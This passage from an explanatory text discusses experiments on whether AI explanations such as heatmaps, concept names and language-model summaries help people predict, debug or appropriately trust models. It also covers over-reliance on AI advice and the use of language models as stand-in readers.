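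Colin and colleagues report their results as ratios, so their "Utility" of 1.34 for Grad-CAM means people were right 1.34 times as often with it as without it. They conclude from the control map that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak because the control map lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third.

They also checked whether a standard measure of faithfulness predicted which maps would help. The measure records how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels a map marks as most important are removed. It did not predict usefulness. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Faithfulness still matters because a reader needs the explanation to be true, but a developer can't use this measure to predict whether people will learn anything from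 a map.

The similarity of the highlighted regions better predicted whether heatmaps helped people. Huskies and wolves had different backgrounds, so knowing where to look was enough. Kit foxes and red foxes both have ears, and a heatmap doesn't show whether their width or their shape mattered. This account is persuasive, though it relies on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

Counterfactual explanations need testing as well. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial images in which the researchers knew exactly which attributes biased a classifier. People identified those attributes no better with counterfactual or concept-based explanations than with no explanation. A sentence about debts of 2.75 is probably easier to use than a pair of slightly different images, but a lender should check this with its own customers.

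### Recognising a name and liking a summary

Recent studies with human participants have often asked for opinions rather than predictions. In one, Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept names in Steerling-8B mean anything to people, since a language model had written them. For each concept they listed words that are unusually common in the passages labelled with it:

lift = frequency of the word in those passages / frequency in all passages

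If "olive" were 20 times as common in passages about Mediterranean cuisine as in the whole collection, its lift would be 20, and it would appear high on the list.

In the first phase, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They named each list and rated how recognisable its concept was. They rated the concept recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted each of 34 lists, without knowing where the names came from.

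| Name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Taken from a different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Taken from a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The last two rows are the study's equivalent of the wrong explanation. They make the result much more convincing because they show that people were not approving every name that sounded reasonable.

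Still, the words came from labelled text, not from Steerling's calculations. People who agree that "sports" fits a list have not learned how the concept affects an output, or whether it also carries hidden information about gender. To test the effect on outputs, researchers would have to ask participants to predict how an answer changes when the concept is suppressed.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) asked more directly whether people liked an explanation. Its system finds the five parts of an image classifier that contributed most to a decision. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then names what each part responds to, explains its role and writes a summary. Twenty-one volunteers judged the explanations for eight images. They agreed 75% of the time that the summary was helpful for understanding the decision, but only 33% of the time that it was more helpful than the five separate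 descriptions. They disagreed with that comparison just as often.

One of the system's explanations shows how little such approval can establish. The classifier had labelled a picture "cheeseburger", and one of the parts involved, which was most active on wooden sticks and matchsticks, was active on the French fries in this picture. GPT-4o said the fries had reinforced the classifier's confidence because they often come with cheeseburgers. That may be true, but GPT-4o had been instructed to look for such links, and a capable writer can connect almost any object on a table to a cheeseburger. The volunteers had no false summaries to compare with the real ones, and nobody asked them to predict what the classifier would do without the fries.

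A developer needs to fix a network's errors as well as predict them, and someone might predict an error perfectly without knowing how to fix it. None of these experiments measured repairs. Barez and colleagues define debugging utility as the share of errors people fix with an explanation minus the share they fix without it. They also suggest asking people to identify the cause of an error, and timing them.

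### Accepting the model's mistakes

An explanation can also change how readily people accept a model's advice. Suppose a bank employee receives a network's recommendation on each of 100 loans, and 80 recommendations are right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
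| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

Without explanations, the employee accepts 70 right recommendations and rejects 10 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 right ones and rejects only 4 wrong ones. Her accuracy is the same, but she now accepts 92 recommendations instead of 80, and the number of wrong ones she accepts rises from 10 to 16 out of 20. A bank that measured only her accuracy would miss this change, and one that measured only how often she accepted recommendations might report it as a success.

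Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this kind of over-reliance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants worked on tasks at which they and the AI system were about equally accurate. The system's advice improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

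An explanation should sometimes reduce trust. The husky task comes from a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who asked people whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing its explanations. The explanations helped people detect its bias. Kůr and colleagues treat greater trust as a promising result, but it is good only if the classifier is trustworthy.

A refused applicant faces a similar danger if a clerk has typed 3 for her debts instead of 2. A fluent letter about excessive debts might make her less likely to check the figure. The lender can test this by planting such mistakes in some of the experimental files and counting how many people notice them with each version of the letter.

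### Attribution graphs and verbalizers

No published experiment appears to test whether attribution graphs or verbalizers' descriptions of activations help people predict or repair a language model. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how long trained people take to read a graph, but reading time doesn't show how much they learned. Verbalizers and introspection adapters did well in some audits, but the investigators in those audits were AI agents.

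Such an experiment could use existing material. One group of developers could study the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and predict what the model answers after somebody suppresses the "capital" features or replaces Texas with California. A second group would get several similar prompts and the model's answers instead of the graph. A third would get the graph with some of its labels swapped. If the third group did as well as the first, people would probably be guessing from their own knowledge of geography.

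For a verbalizer, the obvious simpler aid to compare against is the conversation itself, which helped Claude Opus 4.8 about as much as tools that read activations did. The wrong explanation could be the real one with one claim changed, such as "trademark" replaced with "copyright". If people predict equally well with either version, that claim has not helped them.

The experiment would also need participants who resemble the explanation's intended users. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the subject, or the other way round. For example, a graph that helps the researchers who developed the method might not help an auditor.

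### Language models as stand-in readers

Researchers often replace the human reader with a language model, mainly because people are slow and expensive. For Steerling, a language model rated how well 21.3 million tags fitted the passages they described, while people checked 50 passages. With a language model as the reader, a developer can test thousands of feature labels, compare ten wordings of a letter, or repeat the experiment after every change to the model being explained. The experiments on whether a model's own explanations help predict its answers also used language models as readers.

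In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) directly compared a stand-in for people with real people. They trained sparse autoencoders on an image model and labelled the features much as Bills and colleagues labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons. A language model named each feature, then used the name to predict how active the feature was on new images. The researchers divided each image into 16 squares, and the language model received only another model's descriptions of those squares.

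The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, the score fell to about zero, so the language model was using them.

Sixteen people then explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted where each would be active. Over 14 images, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement might be weak or strong.

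| Feature | Language model's score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Chiaburu and colleagues take the correlation as support for their automatic score. The score may be good enough for choosing between features, since both people and the language model found water easier than branches. But a developer who saw only the correlation of 0.88 would overestimate how well people can use the label, because most participants named the feature correctly and still struggled to predict its activity. Stand-ins can also do worse than people. When shown six further images where the feature was completely inactive, the language model recognised four as inactive, while 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them.

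A language model differs from a human reader in ways that affect the result. It can consider a long list of features at once without tiring. Its background knowledge may be enough to predict the answer without any explanation, which makes the measured utility small even though an explanation might help a person a great deal. It may also use cues that people would miss, especially in text by a similar model. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder is an extreme case, because false statements can help it but would only mislead a person.

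A language model standing in for human participants also does not show whether people will trust an explanation too much. Whether a bank employee stops checking recommendations depends on her workload and on what happens to her if she overrules one, and neither factor affects a model reading the same text.

Steerling's study with people doesn't remove these doubts. Madsen and colleagues argue that it supports using a language model to judge concept names on a large scale. The study shows that people like the names a language model writes, but all its raters were people, so it did not compare a language model's ratings with theirs.

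A sensible compromise is to screen explanations with language models and then test the best ones on people. The developer should also test a few of the explanations that were screened out, in case the screening removes good ones. Testing on people need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues paid each participant 1.40 dollars for five to eight minutes and put the cost of testing one method on one task at about 50 dollars. Testing on specialists such as auditors or doctors would cost far more, and an online crowd is a worse substitute for them than for other readers.

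### How each failure shows

| Failure | Example | What the experiment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but false | A letter that cites a minimum income the network doesn't have | People find it convincing, but predict worse than people without help on questions where it disagrees with the network |
| True but unreadable | The full activation trace, given to a phone customer | Reruns confirm it, but people predict no better with it than without it |
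| Answers another question | "Equal weighting", given to someone who asks why she was refused and others were not | People can repeat it correctly, but still can't say what would have changed the result |
| No better than examples | Feature visualizations in the 2021 experiment | People do better than with no help, but no better than with a few ordinary photographs |
| Encourages over-reliance | Explanations attached to an AI system's advice | People accept more of the advice, including more of the wrong advice |
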